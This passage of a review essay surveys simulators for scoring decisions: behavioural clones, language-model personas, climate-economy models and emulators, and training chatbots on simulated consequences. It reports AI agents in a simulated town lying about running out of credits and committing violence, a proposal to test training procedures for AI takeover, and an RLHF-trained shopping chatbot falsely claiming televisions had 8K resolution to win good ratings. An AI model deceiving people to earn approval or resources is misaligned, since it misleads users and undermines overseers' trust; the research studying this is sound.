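The game suited cloning unusually well. A player's only decision was a single number, and the clones had nearly all the information that a player could have used to make it. The people in the test came from the same recruitment website as the people in the training data. The researchers assigned the rules at random, so when players behaved differently under two rules, the rules were the cause. Governments, by contrast, tend to change taxes during recessions, wars and elections, and a clone trained on the resulting records can easily learn the effect of a recession as if it were the effect of the tax.

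There is also far less data for a country, which has only one history and can't rerun it, than for the 990 games, which amount to 990 small economies played from start to finish.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by many of the same researchers, describes a circular problem. Researchers need accurate clones to find a good new rule, but to train those clones they need data from people who have already lived under it. Repeated cycles of recording, cloning and retraining can gradually solve this. One study in the review started from a random redistribution rule and, after about seven cycles, reached one that was more popular than strong rules designed by people. Such a cycle takes a few hundred volunteers about half an hour each, but with an income tax it would take years and put people's livelihoods at risk.

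Tacchetti and colleagues also note that clones fail to capture how a whole group can shift from one stable pattern of behaviour to another. For example, hardly anyone wants a telephone until enough other people have one, and then almost everyone does. A clone trained on data from the early years would still not buy one later. People who know that their behaviour will train the planner may also act strategically to push it towards rules they like. A company facing a new tax has far more reason to try this than volunteers in a half-hour game. The review concludes that mechanisms designed this way are not ready for use in the real world, especially in areas such as wealth redistribution and public health.

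### Personas built from interviews and surveys

Language-model personas are much more flexible than a clone trained on the common-pool game, which can only play that game. A researcher gives a language model a description of a person and asks it to answer as that person would, on almost any subject. The description may be a few demographic facts, a short biography like those of Karten and colleagues' simulated workers, a set of survey answers or a long interview. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) uses personas grounded in survey data, including the OECD's survey of adult skills, to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. Such personas show what people might think of a policy, but the policy's effects depend on what people would do.

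The best-known test is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The researchers put each full transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The participants also completed surveys and experiments, then repeated them two weeks later, which showed how consistent each person's own responses were.

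On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, the personas chose the participant's answer 68.85% of the time. Random guessing would match 27% of the time. Participants matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time, and dividing 68.85 by 81.25 gives the widely quoted result that the personas were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. Personas that knew only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71% on the same scale, so the two-hour interview added 14 points.

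The November 2026 revision of Park and colleagues' paper used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Personas given both the interview and survey answers now matched the participant about 73% of the time. Participants matched their own answers about 80% of the time, so 73% is close to the limit for questions about attitudes.

The results on economic games were much worse. These games involve real money and measure how much people share, trust and cooperate. Predicting the average choice for every participant would have been off by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The personas were off by 0.27 to 0.29, and the interviews did not help. The personas also chose the most profitable option more often than people do. This is a serious fault in a simulator meant to score economic decisions, because the planner that failed in the redistribution study was trained on purely self-interested players.

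The personas also overreacted to experimental treatments. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both the participants and the personas, comparing a treated group with an untreated one. Even the best-informed personas overstated the effect by a median factor of 4.9, and personas with only demographic facts overstated it by 8.2. The personas were better at predicting the relative sizes of the effects, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effect sizes across the five experiments in the revised paper. The 2024 version reported 0.98, but one experiment in that version had an effect ten times as large as any other, which made a high correlation almost inevitable.

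A simulator that overstates every effect by the same factor can still rank two information campaigns correctly, but it cannot show whether either is worth its cost. If the factor is about 5, a campaign that costs 2 and brings benefits of 1 would appear to bring benefits of about 5, so it would score higher than doing nothing.

### Other evidence on personas

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports worse results. It tested "digital twins", personas of over 2,000 people who had each answered more than 500 questions. The study that created the twins had found them 72% accurate on questions held back from their profiles, or 88% of the people's own consistency, which is very similar to Park and colleagues' result. But in a large set of new preregistered studies with the same people, the twins "largely failed to faithfully mimic human responses". One likely explanation is that the held-back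 questions resembled the ones in the profiles, while the new studies covered different topics. Using simulated people to score a new policy is more like running a new study than predicting held-back answers.

Evidence from Europe suggests that simple methods can achieve much of the accuracy of AI simulations on surveys. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) predicts how demographic groups answer opinion surveys, using a model small enough to run on a laptop. On held-out questions of familiar kinds, about 4.5% of a group's answers would have to change for the predicted distribution to match the real one. The figure was 5.1% for an ordinary statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% for assuming that each group answers like the whole country. The system also got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the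 statistical model. These are real improvements, but a low error on a survey may mostly reflect how similar the answers of groups within a country tend to be.

Personas are therefore most believable when they report opinions on subjects that surveys already cover. They are least reliable when they predict how strongly people will respond to something new or what people will do with money. Scoring a policy requires these predictions.

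### Playing a part and predicting a person

Large numbers of personas can give a false sense of accuracy. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 8.3 billion persona records, about one for every person alive, for testing websites, apps and chatbots on simulated users. In its main reported result, personas correctly showed or suppressed an assigned behaviour in 366 of 400 trials (91.5%).

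The trials covered ten traits, including politeness, humour, use of emoji and the habit of commenting computer code. For each trait, half the personas had instructions to show it and half to do the opposite. Claude Opus 4.8 played the personas and then judged whether they had followed their instructions. The test is useful because personas that ignore their descriptions can't be used to compare different kinds of user. It also revealed some limits of the method. All five personas told to be impolite while operating an app stayed polite, and a different model, GPT-5.6, was never long-winded when instructed to be.

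But a persona can follow its description perfectly and still not behave as real people would. For example, a persona described as careful with money might turn down a subscription. This fits its profile, but only data about people who are careful with money can show whether they would do the same. Li and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that every result concerns the persona and is "not a direct claim about how a person would behave".

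Li and colleagues had three language models play the same set of personas viewing a product page. The share choosing a paid plan ranged from 23.2% to 93.9%, depending on the model. At least one model was therefore wrong by more than 35 percentage points, whatever real customers would have done. Li and colleagues recommend running important tests with more than one model and then checking the results with people. They also warn against using the same model to play the customers and to power the product, because the simulated customers may prefer answers that resemble their own.

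### AI systems in a simulated society

In the work described so far, simulated people help judge a rule or a product. Researchers can also make AI systems the members of a simulated society and watch how they behave. Researchers are then judging the AI systems themselves, so they don't need to assume that the systems resemble people.

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a virtual town with more than 40 places to visit and over 120 possible actions. Ten language-model agents lived there for 15 days. They had to keep up their energy or die, could trade credits, and could pass laws by a 70% vote. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the software allowed all of them. Four versions of the town each ran on a single model, chosen partly for its low cost, and a fifth mixed all four models.

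The towns turned out very differently. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten agents survived, none committed a recorded crime, and they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. With Grok 4.1 Fast, violence and arson spread quickly and every agent died within four days. With Gemini 3 Flash, all ten agents survived, but they kept committing crimes to the end. With GPT-5-mini, the agents committed few crimes, but none of them voted and all ten died. Three agents survived in the mixed town.

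The choice of outcome measure mattered here too. The Claude town had the fewest recorded crimes of the five. But when Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' statements against the record of credits, they confirmed 18 cases in which Claude agents falsely claimed to have run out of credits and asked others for some, more than in any other town.

Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and report one representative run for each. The Grok run shows that a society of such agents can destroy itself, but it gives very little idea of how often that happens. From one collapse in one run, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of collapse extends from 2.5% to 100%. Three collapses in three runs would raise the lower end to about 29%. Akkil and colleagues report that the general pattern was the same across repeated runs, but they give neither the number of runs nor the spread of their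 results. They also warn against using the study to rank models.

The ten agents in a town do not count as ten separate tests, because they influence each other. The paper's most interesting claim is that a model's behaviour depends on the agents around it. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other and in 0.4% when they lived in the mixed town. Calmer neighbours may well have caused the difference, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents. It also had three Gemini agents, two of which committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes while the third committed three. When agents running on the same model differ that much in one town, another run could easily produce a different average.

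### Testing for changes in society as a whole

In the talk *AGI-Complete Evaluation*, Joel Leibo argues for simulating societies to find harms that no single AI system causes. Many conventions survive only because they are hard to break. A fishery can last indefinitely while everyone uses nets, and collapse once people have dynamite. AI makes many actions easier, including producing endless misinformation, and some existing arrangements may depend on those actions staying hard. Leibo calls this an equilibrium selection risk. As more people change their behaviour, others have more reason to follow, so he expects such shifts to take months or a few years. Shifts can also be improvements, and he wants tests to look for both harmful and beneficial ones.

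He proposes agent-based modelling with AI agents, partly because he expects the simulated agents to improve as AI does, which would let the tests keep pace with the systems that make them necessary. But a more capable model does not necessarily imitate people better. When Park and colleagues gave models only demographic facts, the answers from Claude Opus 5.5 varied much less than real people's do, while the older GPT-4o had little of this problem. Clones would not help either, because a clone trained on people who fish with nets has no data about fishing with dynamite. Trained agents may still show that a harmful pattern is possible, even if they can't show how likely it is.

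In the short talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, OpenAI's Adam Kalai proposes testing the procedure that produces an AI system, meaning the code for training it, instead of one finished system. Developers would build many simulated worlds, each with its own artificial training data and inhabitants, and run the whole training procedure separately in each. They would then release each resulting AI into its world and check for outcomes they had defined as failures, such as the AI taking control or someone using it to kill everyone. Nobody could safely run such a test in the real world.

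Using many simulated worlds instead of one provides a statistical guarantee. If a training procedure fails in 1% of worlds, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 randomly drawn worlds is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 runs without a failure, the developers could be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Each run requires training another AI system from scratch, and Kalai acknowledges that the proposal is expensive and needs work before it is practical.

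The guarantee also covers only worlds drawn from the same collection. Kalai hopes that a wide enough variety of simulated worlds would make the real one a plausible member of the collection, so that the developers would not need to get any single simulation exactly right. Variety helps when different worlds are wrong in different ways. If all 300 leave out the same human response, as the traffic simulator left out the side streets, 300 clean runs are no evidence about what happens when people respond that way.

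## Climate and climate-economy simulators

The effects of a climate policy take decades to appear, so people have to choose a policy before they can observe its results. Since the early 1990s, economists have scored such policies with integrated assessment models, which join a model of the economy to a model of the climate. These simulators have an advantage over simulated societies because they rest partly on physics. However, the economic part has to predict the losses from a level of warming that no modern economy has experienced.

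### From output to welfare

The most popular integrated assessment model is the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy (DICE), which the economist William Nordhaus first published in 1992. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, sets out the 2016 version, which treats the world as one economy and advances five years at a time. Its main equations are:

$$
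\begin{aligned}
Y_t &= A_t K_t^{\alpha} L_t^{1-\alpha} && \text{(output)}\\
E_t &= \sigma_t (1-\mu_t) Y_t + E_{\text{land},t} && \text{(emissions)}\\
M_{t+1} &= \Phi_M M_t + (E_t, 0, 0) && \text{(concentration)}\\
T_{t+1} &= \Phi_T T_t + (\xi F_t, 0) && \text{(temperature)}\\
\hat{Y}_t &= \Omega(T_t)\, Y_t - \Psi_t && \text{(output after damage)}\\
W &= \sum_t \beta^t u(C_t, L_t) && \text{(welfare)}
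\end{aligned}
$$

World output *Y* depends on capital *K*, population *L* and productivity *A*. Emissions *E* rise with output and fall with μ, the share of industrial emissions that the decision-maker chooses to prevent. The concentration equation adds the emissions to the atmosphere and moves carbon between the air, the upper ocean and the deep ocean, and *M* holds the amount in each. *T* holds two temperatures, one for the air and one for the ocean. Both respond to *F*, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap. *F* increases by the same amount each time the carbon dioxide in the air doubles.

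Warming then affects the economy. Ω is the fraction of output left after climate damage, and Ψ is the cost of preventing emissions. People consume an amount *C* of what remains and invest the rest, which adds to the capital for the next step. Welfare, *W*, is the sum of the utility of consumption over all future steps, with the same kind of diminishing utility as in the AI Economist. DICE had all the parts of the scoring loop long before anyone attached an AI system to it. The decision is a plan for consumption and emission cuts, *W* is the outcome measure, and conventional software searches for the plan with the highest score.

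DICE uses a discount factor β of 0.985 per year, while the economist Nicholas Stern argued for 0.999 on ethical grounds. Well-being a century from now counts for 22% as much as the same well-being today under DICE's value, and 90% as much under Stern's.

DICE is best known for its estimates of the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide now. A government can use this number to score a decision without running the simulator again. A regulation that prevents emissions at a cost of $50 a tonne is worthwhile if the social cost of carbon is $100 a tonne, but not if it is $25.

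### The damage function

All the harm from warming enters DICE through the damage function, the equation that converts a temperature into an economic loss. Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, give the version that Nordhaus used in 2018:

$$D(T) = 0.00227 \times T^2$$

*T* is the warming in degrees Celsius since pre-industrial times, and *D* is the share of output lost compared with a world without climate change. At 3 °C, the loss is 0.00227 × 9, or 2.0%. At 6 °C, it is 0.00227 × 36, or 8.2%. Nordhaus's own published figures differ slightly, at 2.1% and 7.9%. Doubling the warming quadruples the loss, but the loss remains small beside economic growth. If the economy would have grown to five times its present size without warming, it would grow to 4.6 times its present size with 6 °C of warming.

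The choice of a square matters a great deal, because curves that nearly agree at moderate temperatures can be far apart at high ones:

| Damage function | Output lost at 3 °C | Output lost at 6 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, with the 2018 coefficient | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| Cubic, set to match the quadratic at 3 °C | 2.0% | 16.3% |
| Quadratic plus a seventh-power term | 2.4% | 50% |

The last row illustrates a proposal by the economist Martin Weitzman, described by Cai, to add a steep term so that half of all output is lost at 6 °C. Even with perfect measurements of the damage at 3 °C, researchers could not tell the quadratic curve from the cubic, and could barely tell either from the steepest curve.

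### Attaching reinforcement learning

Conventional software usually finds a single best plan for a given set of equations. Reinforcement learning instead produces a decision rule, which can respond when the simulated world departs from the plan, and it allows several decision-makers to learn at once. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) explains that an integrated assessment model needs little conversion for reinforcement learning. The model's objective can serve as the reward, and the actions can be changes to its parameters over time, such as rates of investment.

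Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, tried this on the AYS model, which is far simpler than DICE. It tracks the excess carbon in the atmosphere (*A*), yearly economic output (*Y*) and the world's stock of knowledge about renewable energy (*S*):

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = E - \frac{A}{\tau_A}, \qquad \frac{dY}{dt} = gY - \theta A Y, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = R - \frac{S}{\tau_S}$$

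Fossil-fuel emissions *E* add carbon to the air, and natural processes slowly remove it. Economic output grows at a rate *g* of 3% a year, minus damage that increases with the amount of carbon in the air. Knowledge grows as people produce renewable energy *R* and fades otherwise, and more knowledge shifts energy use from fossil fuels to renewables.

If nobody intervenes, this simulated world moves from roughly its present state to a stagnant economy that runs on fossil fuels. In the alternative outcome, the excess carbon disappears while output and knowledge grow without limit. Each year, the agent can do nothing, halve economic growth, halve the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels, or do both. The agent's standard reward increases as the world gets further from an upper limit on carbon and a lower limit on output, and the run ends if the world crosses either limit.

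Wolf and colleagues trained agents with four learning methods and three reward functions. The resulting decision rules differed considerably, but the successful agents they examined most closely all acted early. In the first 50 steps, these agents took both measures about three quarters of the time and otherwise made renewables cheaper. They did so even when the reward function halved their reward for taking one measure and cut it by three quarters for taking both. They always failed from some starting points, because demand for energy grew faster than the knowledge needed to supply it from renewables.

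This is modest evidence for acting early, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge, though doing so may well be good advice. The actions are also very different from real policies. A government cannot directly halve the relative cost of renewables, and the simulator does not show which taxes, subsidies or research programmes might achieve that.

### Countries that compete

*Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) places several agents in the AYS model. Each agent has its own economy and knowledge of renewable energy, but all emit into one atmosphere. When every agent had the standard reward for staying away from the limits, groups of six or eight reached the good outcome in 90–94% of runs after long training.

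Success became rare when the agents' rewards conflicted. When an agent with the standard reward was paired with one rewarded only for its own economic output, the two still succeeded sometimes, because carbon damages output, but much less often. An agent rewarded for raising atmospheric carbon prevented its partner from avoiding the limits. Groups of three showed the same pattern. The result with the carbon-raising agent was almost inevitable, and the researchers call that agent slightly unrealistic, so the results with agents rewarded only for output are better evidence.

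In another experiment, which is probably more relevant to real climate politics, the researchers kept the standard reward for both agents but reduced the harm that climate change did to one agent's economy. The sheltered agent earned more, and the pair reached the good outcome less often. When it suffered only a quarter of the usual damage, it behaved much like an agent rewarded for output alone. Countries with the same goals may therefore fail to cooperate simply because some of them suffer less from climate change.

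These failures may partly reflect the learning method. Each agent learned independently, with no model of the others and no way to make an agreement. Rudd-Jones and colleagues suggest that methods with more awareness of other agents might do better. They also discounted later rewards to remove an incentive to delay success. Reaching the good outcome ended the run, so without discounting, an agent could collect more reward by holding off a carbon-maximiser for as long as possible.

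*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) presents RICE-N, a simulator that lets countries negotiate. It extends a version of DICE that divides the world into regions, and some of its developers had worked on the AI Economist. Each region is a reinforcement-learning agent that sets its savings, emission cuts, trade and tariffs, and earns a reward from consuming domestic and foreign goods. Every five-year step begins with negotiations. If a region agrees to prevent at least 20% of its emissions, the software can then stop it from choosing a lower figure.

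RICE-N is meant to score negotiation rules, and Zhang and colleagues launched a competition to design them. They wanted to fill a gap in the scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Those scenarios assign hand-written climate policies to each region, but it is unclear whether self-interested governments would carry them out.

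Blocking forbidden actions leaves out much of the problem, however, because no world authority can force a country to keep its climate promises. Zhang and colleagues recognise that this is unrealistic and suggest an alternative in which regions see who broke an agreement and can learn to punish them. Rules that work under this alternative would be much more convincing than rules that need automatic enforcement. The regions are also fictitious, although the researchers fitted the simulator's structural parameters to real data.

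### The dispute over misspecification

Making the agents more capable does not correct errors in the simulator. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz write that what the agents learn "can only be as valid as the underlying simulator". Economists disagree sharply about how valid integrated assessment models are.

Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, calls integrated assessment models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". He objects most strongly to the damage function, which he says has no basis in theory or data. Economists have measured how output responds to the weather, but only for small fluctuations over short periods, so their measurements cannot show what happens to an economy in the decades after a rise of 5 °C.

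Modellers often deal with uncertainty by running a simulator many times with randomly drawn parameter values. Pindyck argues that this achieves nothing for climate-economy models, because nobody knows the right probabilities for the draws or even the right equation. For example, if the true damage function is cubic, varying the coefficient of a quadratic will not reveal the misspecification.

Pindyck also thinks the models make opinions look like science. Nordhaus estimated the social cost of carbon at $11 a tonne in 2011, while Stern's recommendations in 2007 implied more than $200. They used different models, but Pindyck attributes most of the gap to their different discount rates. He argues that the model is hardly needed if the choice of discount rate nearly determines the answer.

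Keen and colleagues conclude that DICE cannot produce an economic collapse, however severe the damage. This is partly because productivity and population follow paths that the modeller sets in advance, so warming cannot reduce either. Consumption in the model also always jumps to the one level from which the economy converges to a steady state, which excludes every other path. A planner trained in such a simulator would never encounter a collapse, so it could never learn to avoid one.

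Keen and his co-authors also criticise the evidence behind the damage function. Some early estimates treated 87% of industry as immune to climate change because it operates in "controlled environments". Others compared incomes in hot and cold places today and assumed that warming a place over time would have the same effect. Nordhaus cited a 2008 survey of climate tipping points, led by Timothy Lenton, to justify leaving tipping points out of DICE, but Lenton, one of Keen's co-authors, had warned that several could occur this century. Some later studies found much larger losses, including one that projected a 23% fall in average global income by 2100. *Nature* has retracted another prominent estimate.

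Defenders reply that some explicit model is unavoidable, because governments have to put some value on emissions and experts who give opinions without a model still rely on assumptions that nobody else can inspect. A response to Pindyck's earlier work in the magazine Resources accepts that the damage estimates are fragile, but points out that the models' simplifications are visible and draw on detailed studies of particular sectors. It also notes that Pindyck did not want governments to delay action on climate change.

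Cai's review describes how modellers can add the missing uncertainty. In one extension of DICE, the chance of passing a tipping point in each step is

$$p = 1 - e^{-\lambda \max(0,\; T - T_{\min})}$$

The chance is zero until warming passes a threshold, *T*<sub>min</sub>, and rises with each further degree. For example, if λ were 0.01, the chance at 2 °C above the threshold would be about 2% per step. When Cai, Lenton and Thomas Lontzek included five tipping points that could trigger one another, the initial social cost of carbon rose nearly eightfold.

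Keen and colleagues cite this result as evidence against DICE, while Cai presents it as progress in modelling. Both readings are reasonable, because the result shows that the omission was serious and that modellers can correct it. It doesn't fully answer Pindyck's criticism, because the probabilities of tipping came from a survey of experts and the damage after tipping is also an assumption.

Pindyck would rather ask experts directly about catastrophes. For example, they might give a 20% chance of losing 10% of GDP in 50 years, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing 50%, for an expected loss of 7.5%. Dividing the present value of avoiding these losses by the emission cuts needed to avoid them gives a rough social cost of carbon. He admits that this is also a model, but says that anyone can see the guesses in it.

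His method makes it clearer what nobody knows, and it may be good enough for setting a carbon tax. It would be a poor way to score detailed decisions, because it is little help in comparing two policies with the same total emissions but different timing. An integrated assessment model can compare them, but the result deserves little trust if it depends on the damage function at high temperatures.

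### Errors in the climate equations

The climate half of an integrated assessment model is easier to check, because researchers can compare it with much larger physical climate models. *The climate in climate economics* (Folini, Kübler and colleagues, 2022) does this for DICE-2016. One test added 100 billion tonnes of carbon to the simulated air all at once, and another suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide. DICE left too much of the carbon in the air and warmed too slowly.

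DICE did much better in tests that resembled real conditions, with carbon dioxide rising gradually or following standard scenarios. Folini and colleagues found that its two errors partly cancelled out. Its temperatures fell within the range of the physical models in the scenario without new climate policies. They fell outside that range under the emission cuts that DICE calculated to be optimal, and were higher than in even the hottest of the main recalibrated versions. Someone who tested only the scenario without new policies could easily have missed this problem.

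Better parameter values largely fixed these errors, so they came mostly from poor calibration rather than misspecification. But the physical models also disagree with one another. In the calibrations that Folini and colleagues took from them, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from 2.15 °C to 4.55 °C. With a quadratic damage function, the choice among calibrations consistent with climate science changed the social cost of carbon by a factor of four. A range from $25 to $100 a tonne, for example, could reverse the verdict on the regulation that costs $50 a tonne.

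The recalibration also weakens one of Pindyck's arguments. Matching DICE-2016 to the average of the physical models left the social cost of carbon about the same but made it much less sensitive to the discount rate. So, at least in DICE-2016, some of that sensitivity came from faulty climate equations.

### Physical models and their emulators

Physical climate models divide the atmosphere and ocean into a grid and calculate how air, water and heat move between the cells. They are far more detailed than the climate equations in DICE, but Folini and colleagues note that one of the most popular models needs over 3,000 processor-hours to simulate a single year. This makes such models impractical for scoring thousands of candidate decisions.

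An emulator is a fast model trained to approximate a slower simulator. In *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026) point out that an emulator trained to copy a physical model also copies its biases, and that a high score on a standard benchmark does not guarantee the emulator will be useful for a particular task. They examined the 60 papers that had cited ACE2, a global climate emulator, by June 2026 and found that only two had used it in a practical application to produce new knowledge.

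Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay used both kinds of simulator to design a form of geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to offset warming (*Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, September 2026). They made the simulated sea surface 4 °C warmer everywhere, then searched for a pattern of ocean cooling that would return land temperatures to normal. The pattern had five adjustable parts, each of which cooled a band of ocean at a different latitude.

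They optimised the cooling in JAX-GCM, a physical model of the atmosphere. The model is differentiable, so software can work backwards through its calculations to find how a small change to the cooling in each band would affect the result. One pass covers all five bands, so the optimiser doesn't need a separate simulation for each. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, these calculations became unreliable somewhere between two and four weeks ahead. The researchers therefore optimised the cooling for eight days, let the simulated weather advance, and repeated the process for two years.

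The choice of outcome measure had a large effect on the optimiser's solution. When the optimiser had to correct only the average land temperature, it concentrated the cooling at the equator and reduced rainfall there. When it also had to match the pattern of temperatures across the land, it spread the cooling more widely, and rainfall returned almost to normal even though it was not part of the score. Both versions removed more than 90% of the average warming on land, so a score based only on that average would not have shown the difference.

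### Replaying the strategy in other models

A strategy can succeed in one simulator by exploiting its errors, and running the strategy in other simulators is one way to check for this. Dubey and colleagues ran the wider cooling strategy for a year, without further optimisation, in LUCIE, an emulator that learned from a reconstruction of past weather, and in NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned components. They compared the strategy with a uniform baseline that cooled all five bands by 4 °C.

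The gain is the factor by which an intervention reduces the mean squared error in the map of conditions on land. A gain of 10 means that a tenth of the error caused by the warming remains, and a gain of 1 means no improvement.

| Model | Temperature gain, learned strategy | Temperature gain, uniform cooling | Rainfall gain, learned strategy | Rainfall gain, uniform cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
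| JAX-GCM | 25.3 | 16.9 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| LUCIE | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| NeuralGCM | 21.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The learned strategy also outperformed uniform cooling in both other models, for rainfall as well as temperature. Uniform cooling was better, however, at restoring the average land temperature in JAX-GCM and NeuralGCM. In JAX-GCM it came within 0.05 °C of the target, while the learned strategy left the land 0.25 °C too warm. When the researchers extended the replay to a year and a half, the learned strategy kept its advantage in JAX-GCM and LUCIE, but NeuralGCM became unstable after about 14 months.

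This is good evidence that the strategy did not depend on a quirk of JAX-GCM alone. But the two models are not fully independent, because JAX-GCM uses part of NeuralGCM to calculate the large-scale movement of air. The strategy did far less well in LUCIE, which has less in common with JAX-GCM. LUCIE also seems poorly suited to testing this problem, since its land warmed by only 1.8 °C when the sea warmed by 4 °C, compared with 3.8 °C and 3.9 °C in the other two models.

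The choice of model would also have changed the design. When Dubey and colleagues optimised the cooling separately in each model, the designs from NeuralGCM and JAX-GCM cooled the band at 45° north the most. The design from LUCIE cooled that band the least and concentrated on the subtropics. They also cite earlier work on reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, in which two versions of the same climate model led to substantially different strategies.

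All three simulations also share some omissions, which replaying the strategy in them cannot reveal. The researchers set the sea-surface temperatures directly, so the ocean could not respond to the cooling, and they did not simulate the clouds or particles needed to produce that cooling. The problem was unusually easy because the warming was uniform, and cooling every band by the same 4 °C removed most of it in two of the models. The researchers describe their work as a demonstration of a method, not an intervention ready for use.

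### Emulators outside their training climate

LUCIE's weak response to warmer seas is an example of a wider problem. Emulators learn from past or present climates, but people want to use them for future ones. In *No Epoch Like the Present* (May 2026), Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues tested how quickly emulators lose accuracy as conditions move away from the training data.

Nobody has observations of the future climate, so the researchers used changes of season as a substitute. To check whether this was reasonable, they first trained up to 200 small neural networks to predict rainfall. In three of four regions, the designs that performed best after a change of season also tended to perform best when trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025.

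For the main test, the researchers trained emulators of small-scale processes, such as cloud formation, on one season and tested them on the others. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they divided each emulator's error by the error of one trained on the test season. Across 336 trained emulators and 1,008 tests, this ratio generally rose as the training and test seasons became less alike. The pattern held across regions and types of neural network.

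These emulators replace only part of a climate model, so the results don't directly measure how wrong a global emulator such as LUCIE would be. But the problem is serious for scoring climate policies, because a search over possible interventions will produce many conditions that no training data contain. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also consider uniform sea-surface warming an unrealistic test, since real warming varies from place to place. Dubey and colleagues used uniform warming, so their replay may be weak evidence of how the emulators would behave in a realistic future.

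A set of physical formulas for predicting the sunlight and heat that reach the ground, with only 38 adjustable parameters, lost the least accuracy when the season changed, but it was also the least accurate method in the season it was fitted to. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues then trained separate neural networks for clear and cloudy skies and gave each one only the relevant information. Together, these networks generalized to new seasons better than the other neural networks did, and they were more accurate than the physical formulas in conditions like those in their training data. However, the researchers had to know beforehand which divisions would still make sense in a different climate, and that is much easier to know for sunlight and clouds than for the economic damage from warming.

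## Training language models on simulated consequences

The simulators described so far score decisions expressed in numbers, such as tax rates or a pattern of ocean cooling. A chatbot's decisions are mostly advice in words, and advice affects the world only if somebody follows it. To score advice, a simulator has to predict what the person receiving it will do and what will happen afterwards.

Two 2025 methods use a language model to simulate consequences and train a chatbot on the results. Hindsight simulation predicts how a single decision will turn out for the person who made it. Long-horizon event projection predicts how the chatbot's advice might affect a whole society over months or years. The evidence for hindsight simulation is much stronger, mainly because its experiments took place in a small artificial shop where the researchers knew the right answers.

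### Foresight value and hindsight value

The usual way to train a chatbot on people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chatbot trained this way can earn better ratings by making people too optimistic about its advice. Someone who rates advice straight after a conversation has to guess how well it will work, and the chatbot has just supplied much of the information for that guess.

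The researchers express the difference between guessing and knowing with two quantities:

$$
\text{foresight value} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big], \qquad \text{hindsight value} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]
$$

Here *s* is the true state of affairs, such as which features a television has, and *z* is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. *EU* is the expected utility of what the customer does next. It depends on *z* in both formulas because the conversation influences what the customer buys. Foresight value takes the facts from the customer's own beliefs, *b*, which the chatbot has influenced, while hindsight value takes them from the predictions of a world model, *P*, based on information *w* that leaves out the conversation.

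Suppose a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has a certain feature and −1 if it doesn't. If a chatbot makes the customer 95% sure that the television has the feature, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9. If the world model assigns the feature a probability of 10%, the hindsight value of the same purchase is 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8.

### One shopping conversation

In one of Liang and colleagues' simulated conversations, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, which gives a very sharp picture. The shop has three sets, all 4K, priced at $1,021, $1,486 and $1,816. The chatbot can see a list of their features, but the customer can see only the prices.

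A chatbot trained on immediate ratings replied that the two cheaper televisions had 8K resolution. The customer chose the one for $1,021, saving $465. Under ordinary RLHF, the customer would rate the service at this point, while still pleased with the purchase. Under hindsight simulation, the customer first learns how the purchase turned out, in this case that the television is only 4K, and then rates the service. A chatbot trained in this way told the customer that none of the televisions was 8K, and the customer bought nothing.

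The researchers' outcome measure, which they call true utility, is:

$$
U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the item lacks the required feature} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable item}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if the item has it} \end{cases}
$$

The false answer therefore scored −1 and the honest one 0. In another conversation, two sets did have 8K resolution, at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one would score 1, and buying the more expensive one 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

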